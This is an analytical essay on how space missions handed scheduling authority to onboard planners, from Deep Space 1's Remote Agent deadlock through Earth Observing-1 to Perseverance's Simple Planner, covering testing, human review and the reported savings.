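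The experiment started at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. Almost at once, telemetry showed the planner searching differently from its copy on the ground, which worried the team even though the resulting plan was correct. The spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, so its planner was solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes, and admit that their unease was much like that of autonomy's critics. It also shows a weakness in approving test results, because they apply to the flight only if the inputs match, and nobody had noticed that the target files differed.

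The planner then handled a simulated fault in the camera switch by making a new plan. At about 7:00 the next morning, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, and controllers halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily (1999).

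The cause was a timing error between two parts of the executive that ran at the same time. One part checked for new events and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next event woke it. In flight, an event arrived between the check and the sleep. The first part went to sleep anyway, while the second waited for a signal that only the first could send. Both then waited indefinitely, a condition called deadlock. Making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt would have prevented it.

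### Why testing and review missed it

The plan was valid, so human review and approval would not have prevented the deadlock, and the automatic plan checker could not have detected it either. The engineers who read the test records had seen only runs in which the timing happened to work.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. Nayak and colleagues say the two parts had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. That record does not rule out a substantial risk in flight. If 3,000 races produce no failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would give a flight with 100 races about a 10% chance of at least one deadlock. The ground results also may not have applied in space, because such errors are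 very sensitive to what else the computer is doing.

In 1997 Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order in which simultaneous processes can run. They found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. But writing a simplified model of the code took about 12 person-weeks, and they aimed to evaluate the method rather than to approve the Remote Agent. The code that failed in flight was written after they had finished.

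After the failure, the group asked for the source code and found the error over a weekend. They knew that it involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. We therefore can't infer from their success how long it would have taken to search the whole program without those clues.

The team focused its formal tests on the model of the spacecraft and assumed that these tests would also exercise the underlying software. Bernard and colleagues later concluded that they should have thoroughly validated that software separately.

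### New goals, but no new code

The first run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. Overnight, the team designed a six-hour scenario to cover the rest, wrote a fix for the deadlock and tested both. The mission's managers accepted the new scenario but refused to send the fix, because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to happen again in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

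This decision was sensible because the managers knew how the existing error behaved and how to recover from it, while a hurried correction could have introduced an error that nobody understood. They had taken the same view before the flight, when review boards became steadily less willing to change the software. The Remote Agent team's own board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten.

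During the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost, so the Remote Agent's information about the spacecraft was no longer accurate. The error was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported that the experiment had demonstrated every capability it set out to, such as planning on board, rejecting a low-priority goal that would not fit, and replanning after a failure. This showed that the Remote Agent could do these things, but not how reliably. Each run encountered an unexpected software problem within about a day, and the experiment never led to routine use of the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1.

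### Earth Observing-1 goes from experiment to routine

Earth Observing-1 was better suited to a long trial because it orbited Earth and did much the same work each week. Its software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, looked for changes such as volcanic eruptions, floods and melting snow (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*).

The mission divided planning between two programs. ASPEN, on the ground, built the observation schedule, which could cover a week, and CASPER, on the satellite, could change it. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, say that CASPER's core came from ASPEN, so the two programs planned in similar ways.

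Suppose ASPEN has scheduled an image of a volcano for Monday and an image of a forest for Tuesday. On Monday, the satellite's image analysis detects an eruption and requests another image of the volcano. CASPER replaces the forest image with the new observation if it satisfies its constraints, and a separate program, Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), carries out the revised schedule. People have approved which kinds of events warrant a response and the rules for responding, but they may not learn of this change until the images arrive.

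The team used several layers of software to protect the satellite, and engineers reviewed the models before use. For example, if an instrument might overheat when left on for more than 20 minutes, the planner's model could require the spacecraft to turn it off within 20 minutes of turning it on. The program that carries out the plan could separately time the instrument and turn it off if the planned command failed. However, this second layer would not catch a wrong limit that both layers shared.

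Control passed to the software over more than a year. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) dates experimental use from 2003 and the software's role as the primary operations system from November 2004. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives January 2004 as the start of onboard operation. The start dates probably differ because the team tested parts of the package before the whole. Several anomalies occurred during flight testing, and the team took steps to stop each from recurring.

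In routine use, the planning system controlled all the satellite's activities except manoeuvres. By 2008, ground software could also send commands and confirm them without human input, and it alerted staff when telemetry looked abnormal. Staff still analysed telemetry, designed manoeuvres and wrote new types of command sequence. They had largely stopped approving individual schedules and instead concentrated on unusual events and work that needed judgement.

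### The reported savings

Steve Chien, who led much of this work at JPL, told Space.com in *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* that the mission's yearly cost had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million since the software came into use. He said the saving had probably helped extend the mission to October 2007.

The 56% cut doesn't show how much onboard planning saved by itself, because ASPEN also automated scheduling on the ground and might have provided much of the benefit even if CASPER had never flown.

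Chien also said that scientists were 100 times more likely to receive data with valuable information about the changes they were studying. This can be true without the satellite producing 100 times as much science. If a volcano is active 1% of the time, about one in 100 images taken at random times will show activity. If the satellite sends back only images in which it detects activity, nearly all of them could be useful, but they would show the same eruptions. The larger scientific gain came from taking extra images of an eruption while it continued.

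### What each stage can reveal

Missions can reduce the risk of a new planner by giving it authority gradually. In shadow running, the planner works beside the existing process and people compare the results, as on Mars Express before it adopted MEXAR2. Deep Space 1's ground copy of the planner similarly let the team predict what the onboard planner would do. Checking plans in these ways tests their quality, but it could not have exposed the deadlock, which appeared only when the executive carried out a plan.

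Giving the software real control for a limited period tests execution, but a short trial will usually find only common errors. The Remote Agent's two runs lasted about 35 hours in total. An error that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 3% chance of appearing in a 35-hour trial, but would be expected to appear eight or nine times in a year of continuous use. Earth Observing-1's long experimental phase was therefore much stronger preparation for routine use, which lasted more than twelve years.

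People need to be able to take control back during these trials. On Deep Space 1 they could do so with a single command, but nine hours passed between the discovery that the engine was still running and the end of the experiment. That delay was acceptable during a quiet cruise with a healthy spacecraft, but it might not have been in the last hours before an asteroid flyby.

Testing can replace some of this experience. Chien (2025) notes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the team behind Perseverance's onboard planner relied less on testing whole scenarios than the Earth Observing-1 team did.

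### AEGIS approved, CASPER turned down

In 2007, engineers proposed two kinds of autonomy for Spirit and Opportunity: an onboard CASPER scheduler, and AEGIS, which picks targets for a rover's instruments from images the rover takes. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the mission approved AEGIS but not CASPER, and they don't give the reasons.

The team could probably limit the harm from AEGIS more easily than the harm from a scheduler. They could set aside half an hour for an observation and let the rover choose the rock. A poor choice would waste that half-hour, but the drive, the heating and the communication pass would still happen when people had planned them. A scheduler could move any of these, so a mistake might drain the battery or make the rover miss its pass. The mission would also have had to test a scheduler against far more situations.

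Limited computing power may also have been a reason not to use CASPER on the Mars rovers. *Enhancing science and automating operations using onboard autonomy* (2009) says that Earth Observing-1's very limited computer had constrained its software. The paper also describes deployments of that software to the rovers as under way, though this presumably refers to the image analysis rather than the scheduler. Cost may have been another reason, since the rovers' operators already had a working planner on the ground, MAPGEN.

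AEGIS began operating on the older rovers in 2010, on Curiosity in 2016 and on Perseverance in 2022. Curiosity's designers had considered an onboard scheduler but left it out.

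## Approving constraints instead of a fixed schedule on Perseverance

Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has used the kind of onboard scheduler that Curiosity's designers left out. JPL uses the name Simple Planner for both the onboard scheduler and the ground software that operators use to prepare and check plans. People still approve every activity before uplink, but they usually approve a range of times for it rather than one start time.

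### What the team approves

Perseverance used to follow a master sequence, a command file that gave the start of each block of work to the second. The team now sends a plan file with conditions for each block. Connell and colleagues compare the two for the same sol:

| Activity | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote observations | Start at 11:54:30, stop by 13:05:38 | Run between 11:30 and 13:30 for about 53 minutes, with the mast and cameras heated |
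| Drive | Start at 13:12:34, stop by 15:10:21 | Start after the observations, with the wheels heated, and don't overlap a relay pass |
| Images after the drive | Start at 15:19:50, stop by 15:53:54 | Start after the drive, and don't overlap the remote observations |

The master sequence reserves 71 minutes for observations that should take 53. If they do take 53, the rover drains its battery by staying awake with nothing to do until the drive. With a plan file, the rover can start the drive early or go to sleep.

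Operators also give each activity a priority, an energy estimate and, where needed, a time by which the rover must stop it. For the plan as a whole, they set the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan starts. The onboard planner works out the start times, the heating and the sleep periods.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the onboard planner has no control over communication passes and can only start command sequences that people have prepared. The rover may therefore take a photograph at an unexpected time, but it will be the photograph that the scientists requested. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) recounts that the developers stressed to the science team that it would still control the content of its activities and the times when the rover could do them.

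A time window is harder to review than a single time. Suppose a scientist wants to film dust devils at about 13:00 and enters a window from 10:00 to 16:00. The ground schedule shows the film at 13:00, because a drive fills the morning, and the scientist is satisfied. If the drive stops with a fault at 10:30, the rover may film then instead. The scientist should have checked that every time in the window was acceptable, even though the schedule showed only one.

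Windows can also be too strict. When operators combined several time windows, the software at first allowed only the times that fell within all of them. Windows of 11:00–13:00 and 12:30–15:00, for example, would leave only half an hour. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, report that this felt "draconian". All the teams accepted a looser method that should still work 99% of the time.

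### One rescheduling, step by step

The rover makes a new schedule when a plan starts, when it wakes up, and about once an hour while it is awake. It also does so when an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than scheduled. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give a range of 5 to 55 scheduling cycles per sol in flight, with an average of about 16. Each cycle works roughly like this:

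1. The planner reads the battery charge and the state of the equipment. It leaves unchanged any activity that is due to start very soon, because the rover might otherwise begin the activity while the planner was still moving it.
2. It takes the waiting activity with the highest priority and finds the start times that its window and dependencies allow. It then removes the times when the rover would lack energy or when another activity would need the same equipment.
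3. It puts the activity at one of the remaining times, usually the earliest, and adds any heating and waking time. Then it goes on to the next activity and never moves the ones it has already placed in that cycle.
4. If an activity has no remaining times, the planner leaves it out. A later cycle may still find room for it.

The protected period in the first step, called the commit window, has a fixed length. Researchers had found a way to predict how long each calculation would take, which would have allowed a shorter window when the calculation was likely to be short. The developers decided that the gain did not justify the extra flight software and testing.

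The rover's processor runs at only 133 MHz, and about 90 software tasks share it. A scheduling cycle averaged six seconds in the first year. To reduce the work, the planner handles a limited number of activities at a time and adds others from a waiting list as space becomes available.

Between these cycles, a second program checks the schedule about once a second. If the rover is idle and the next activity could already run, the program starts it early. If an activity isn't ready, the program delays it, and if the delay becomes too long, it skips the activity and the planner makes a new schedule.

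### A drive that ends early

Suppose the team sends the invented rover day as a plan file. The second photograph can start any time from 12:00 to 15:10. An atmospheric scientist adds an optional 20-minute film of dust devils. The film can start any time from 11:00 to 14:00 and uses 40 watt-hours. The battery begins the day at 700 watt-hours and must not fall below 200.

In the morning, the planner places the five required activities first. They use 480 watt-hours and leave 220. The film would reduce that to 180, so the planner leaves it out.

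The drive then ends at 11:30 instead of 12:00 and uses 170 watt-hours instead of 250, which leaves 390 in the battery. The early finish triggers a new schedule. The relay pass stays at 15:40 and the photograph at 12:00, and those two activities would leave 300 watt-hours. The film now fits between the drive and the photograph, and the day ends with 260 watt-hours.

If the drive instead lasts until 12:18 and uses 300 watt-hours, the battery has 260 left. The relay pass reduces that to 210, and the photograph would reduce it to 170, so the planner drops the photograph even though the team had marked it as required. The scientists find out only when the data arrive.

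Operators could have saved enough energy for the photograph by giving the drive a cutoff time of 12:00, though the rover might then have stopped short of its target. Reviewers have to decide beforehand whether they would rather lose distance or images, because nobody can ask them once the drive is running late.

### Simulating one day instead of all of them

A reviewer can read the whole plan file, but not every schedule that could result from it. If ten activities can each end early, on time or late, there are 59,049 combinations, before counting differences in temperature or battery charge. Simulating them all at one minute each would take 41 days.

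The developers' original idea, which Hazelrig and colleagues call "Simulate the Multiverse", was for the team to simulate many possible versions of the plan, change the plan to avoid the bad outcomes, and then approve it. In current practice, the team simulates the most likely version, approves the plan and deals with real problems if they occur.

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the constraints already rule out most of the variation in how a plan can run. Dependencies, heating, science windows and limits on parallel work generally determine how the day will go, even if two activities swap places. The team also avoids plans with very different possible outcomes, such as one in which the rover might either drive or drill a rock.

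The rover's safety doesn't depend on whether operators simulated the right schedule. Gaines explains that the onboard planner works on top of the same protections that guard against human command errors. These protections block incompatible activities and respond to dangerous temperatures, power use or battery charge. The developers also added monitors for battery charge and errors in the plan.

The new approach seems sensible for daily work, because the protections should prevent most bad schedules from causing anything worse than a lost observation. But one simulation is a poor way to find the unusual combination of events that would cause that loss. The ground simulator also reschedules at different moments from the rover, because simulated activities take different lengths of time from real ones. Simulating a few extreme cases, such as a cold morning when every activity runs late, would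 take far less time than simulating thousands of combinations and might expose a weak plan. Hazelrig and colleagues don't say whether the team runs such cases.

Much of the checking happened before the planner went into use. Testers began their main campaign after Perseverance had spent about 500 sols on Mars, so they could convert plans that had run there into the new format. They completed 182 test cases, most of which targeted a single capability, such as heating or the handover between plans. They dropped a formal set of randomised simulations because they had real flight data, although Reich and Chien say the simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

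The test campaign produced 59 reports of problems with the onboard planner, and flight had produced six by February 2025. Testing therefore found about nine in ten of the problems known by then. Its share of all existing problems is unknown, since the rover may still meet conditions that nobody has tested.

Some review now takes place after the plan has run. The approved plan used to be an adequate record of what the rover did and when, but the actual schedule can now differ greatly from it. Software therefore makes a new copy of the plan with the times from the latest downlink. Engineers use this copy to understand the sol and to start the next simulation from the right state. They can also rerun the onboard planner's code on Earth with the rover's recorded starting conditions to trace why the planner dropped or moved an activity.

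### Rehearsing the new way of working

The project had hoped to start using Simple Planner within 90 days of landing, but missed that goal by more than two years. By then, the mission had an established routine that it couldn't easily stop for a trial.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Tests on the engineering rover on Earth, including the first drive under the planner's control |
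| April to September 2023 | Tabletop exercises with the ground tools |
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Perseverance, called first-time activities |
| July 2023 | Training for more than 150 staff |
| 2–14 August 2023 | Full rehearsal with the engineering rover |
| 25 August 2023 | Start of planning with constraints |
| 5 October 2023 | Start of routine use of the onboard planner |

The first-time activities gradually gave the planner more control. In the first, it controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes and handled dummy activities that moved no equipment. It started some early or late and stopped others that ran too long. The second added communication passes, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real engineering and science work.

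These trials showed that the software worked on Mars, but engineers had written the plans well in advance. The August rehearsal tested whether the team could prepare such plans in a normal shift. Staff planned a sol, ran it on the engineering rover, and used the resulting data to plan the next one. They were also operating Perseverance at the time, so they had to plan on days when they normally would not have. Waldram notes that JPL has rarely, if ever, attempted a rehearsal of this kind during Mars surface operations.

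The team met every objective of the rehearsal except one. Heating that continued from one plan into the next worked only partly.

The training consisted of seven live sessions with more than ten hours of material. For about the first six months, an expert called the onboard planner chair also took part in preparing plans and analysing the results. The chair helped colleagues understand the planner's behaviour, checked its new files and produced the record of what the rover had actually done. Other engineers then took over these duties. Having the chair there was probably useful because a course can teach concepts such as time windows, but operators may not know what to ask until the rover does something unexpected.

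Managers had also agreed on criteria for returning to the master sequence, including limits on shift length and simulator faults that left commands unchecked. They were most cautious about heating, and expected to go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

### From fixed order to optional activities

The first version, SP1, kept activities in the order that people had approved but let them become shorter or longer and start earlier or later, which Waldram compares to an accordion. The ground software automatically added constraints to enforce the order and limit how far activities could move. If the rover finished early, it could sleep and save the energy for another sol.

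SP1 let reviewers get used to moving start times before they had to consider changes in the order of activities. It also left some of the planner's capabilities unused, so the team's main priority after October 2023 was to remove the extra restrictions.

The second version, SP2, lets the rover reorder activities within the operators' constraints, extend drives and add optional activities. The developers had planned a third version, which would have let the rover pause activities for relay passes, among other features. Moffi, Chien and colleagues say in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (2024) that the simpler system already saved enough time and energy to meet the mission's objectives.

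Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than developing the software. Some of the distrust arose because the planner starts activities as early as possible, which surprised experienced operators. The developers trained the operators to expect this and added a ground tool that could adjust the windows to save energy.

### Two years of results

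| Up to | Plans | Sols | Requested activities carried out | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km |
| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km |

Waldram gives the first set of figures and Chien the second. The third comes from the abstract of a talk Chien was due to give on 7 October 2026, and appears to be the latest published total. By September 2025, the rover was averaging about 18 requested activities a sol.

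The planner's clearest benefit came early. On sols 942 and 947, Perseverance failed to collect rock samples, and after each attempt the planner put the rover to sleep instead of keeping it awake until a scheduled finishing time. Moffi and colleagues say this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and allowed another attempt on the next sol. Under the old system, the team would have needed a sol to recharge the battery.

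The planner also made drives longer. In roughly its first year, it added nearly 800 metres of driving, including 75 metres on a single drive. The total added is about 6% of the 13 km the rover drove under the planner's control up to January 2025.

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that the rover successfully carried out 96% of optional activities, which raised the total number of activities by about 7.7%. The high success rate is consistent with the over-cautious battery predictions described earlier. If nearly every optional activity fits, the team could probably have planned many of them as required ones. The 7.7% is a count of activities, many of them short atmospheric observations, so it doesn't measure how much the science increased.

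One optional dust devil film ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing dust devils. The scientist was delighted, but the planner doesn't account for when dust devils are common. It could just as easily have moved the film from a good time to a poor one within the same window.

The benefit to SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, depended less on luck. Engineers used to heat it according to cautious predictions, which often left it warmer than ideal. The onboard planner can start heating later on a warm day, or begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready, so SHERLOC takes more measurements near its best temperature.

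Saved energy isn't always useful. If the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the rover awake to prevent overcharging. According to Waldram, this draws the battery lower than sending the surplus through resistors would. The team can use more of the surplus by adding optional activities or letting the battery run lower.

### Heating errors that reviewers missed

Simple Planner was the subject of 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports up to early 2025, or about one for every ten plans. Waldram counted almost anything new in operations as an anomaly, and staff caught far more of these problems on the ground than in flight.

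The developers' other counts are lower because they cover only the flight software. Gaines counts five reports that involved flaws in the onboard planner. Two of the five incidents led to the loss of an activity. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, but the software was only part of the cause. In the other, the team started a plan in an unusual way through a relay orbiter, and the rover rejected the plan file.

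Waldram attributes three and a half of six reports of failed activities to heating data. The half presumably reflects a failure with more than one cause. The onboard planner needs data on which equipment each activity requires and how long that equipment takes to warm up at different times of day. Engineers had to prepare these data with new scripts and procedures. The automation was imperfect, so people reviewed the results by hand, but some errors still got through.

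Waldram doesn't describe the individual mistakes. In a hypothetical case, the data might allow 40 minutes to warm a camera at 09:00 when it needs 55. On Mars, the rover measures the temperature and keeps heating, so the camera is ready 15 minutes late. If the observation can start no more than 10 minutes late, the rover skips it.

Under a master sequence, the same error would often have gone unnoticed, because engineers added large margins to every heating period. The onboard planner saves energy partly by using smaller margins, so it needs more accurate data. It can compensate for a bad estimate by heating for longer, but only if the approved window leaves enough time.

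Reviewers also can't see all the margins. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the developers had to work around limits in the existing hardware and flight software, which reduced the heating margins, sometimes to below zero. The operators' displays don't show these margins, so the rover can appear to break the laws of physics.

The artificial "shock absorber" activity described earlier gives some protection. The ground software adds it 20 minutes before any heated activity that has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, which would have covered the 15-minute error in the invented case. The added activity uses extra energy even when the original estimate was right, but it doesn't rely on a tired reviewer to notice a bad estimate.

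Some equipment needs more specific rules. Turning the sample handling arm's heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which can affect its force sensor or damage hardware. To avoid this, operators have to keep the rover awake across several activities, even when the planner would save energy by letting it sleep.

### Evidence from the people who built it

All these results come from people who developed Simple Planner or helped introduce it. They had access to the data, but also good reason to present the project as a success. They have not published a controlled comparison with the master sequence, and the terrain, the ground software and the team's experience all changed during the same period. Before the rollout, a mission analysis predicted that Simple Planner would shorten the prime mission by about 70 sols, but the later talks don't include a measured figure for comparison.

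A fairer test would simulate both methods with the same requests, using temperatures and activity durations recorded over several hundred sols. Scientists could then compare the two sets of completed observations without knowing which method produced each.

The mission's continued use of the planner is better evidence than the percentages. As of September 2025, the team had gone back to the master sequence only for safe mode, software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts communication with Mars. The team also trusted the planner with important work. On sol 1215, during a three-sol plan that the planner controlled, Perseverance collected a rock sample that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life.

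Continued use doesn't prove every reported gain is accurate, since going back would have meant keeping up two sets of procedures and training. But the managers had set out before they started what would make them go back, and heating problems did occur. They evidently judged them mild enough to fix while the planner remained in use.
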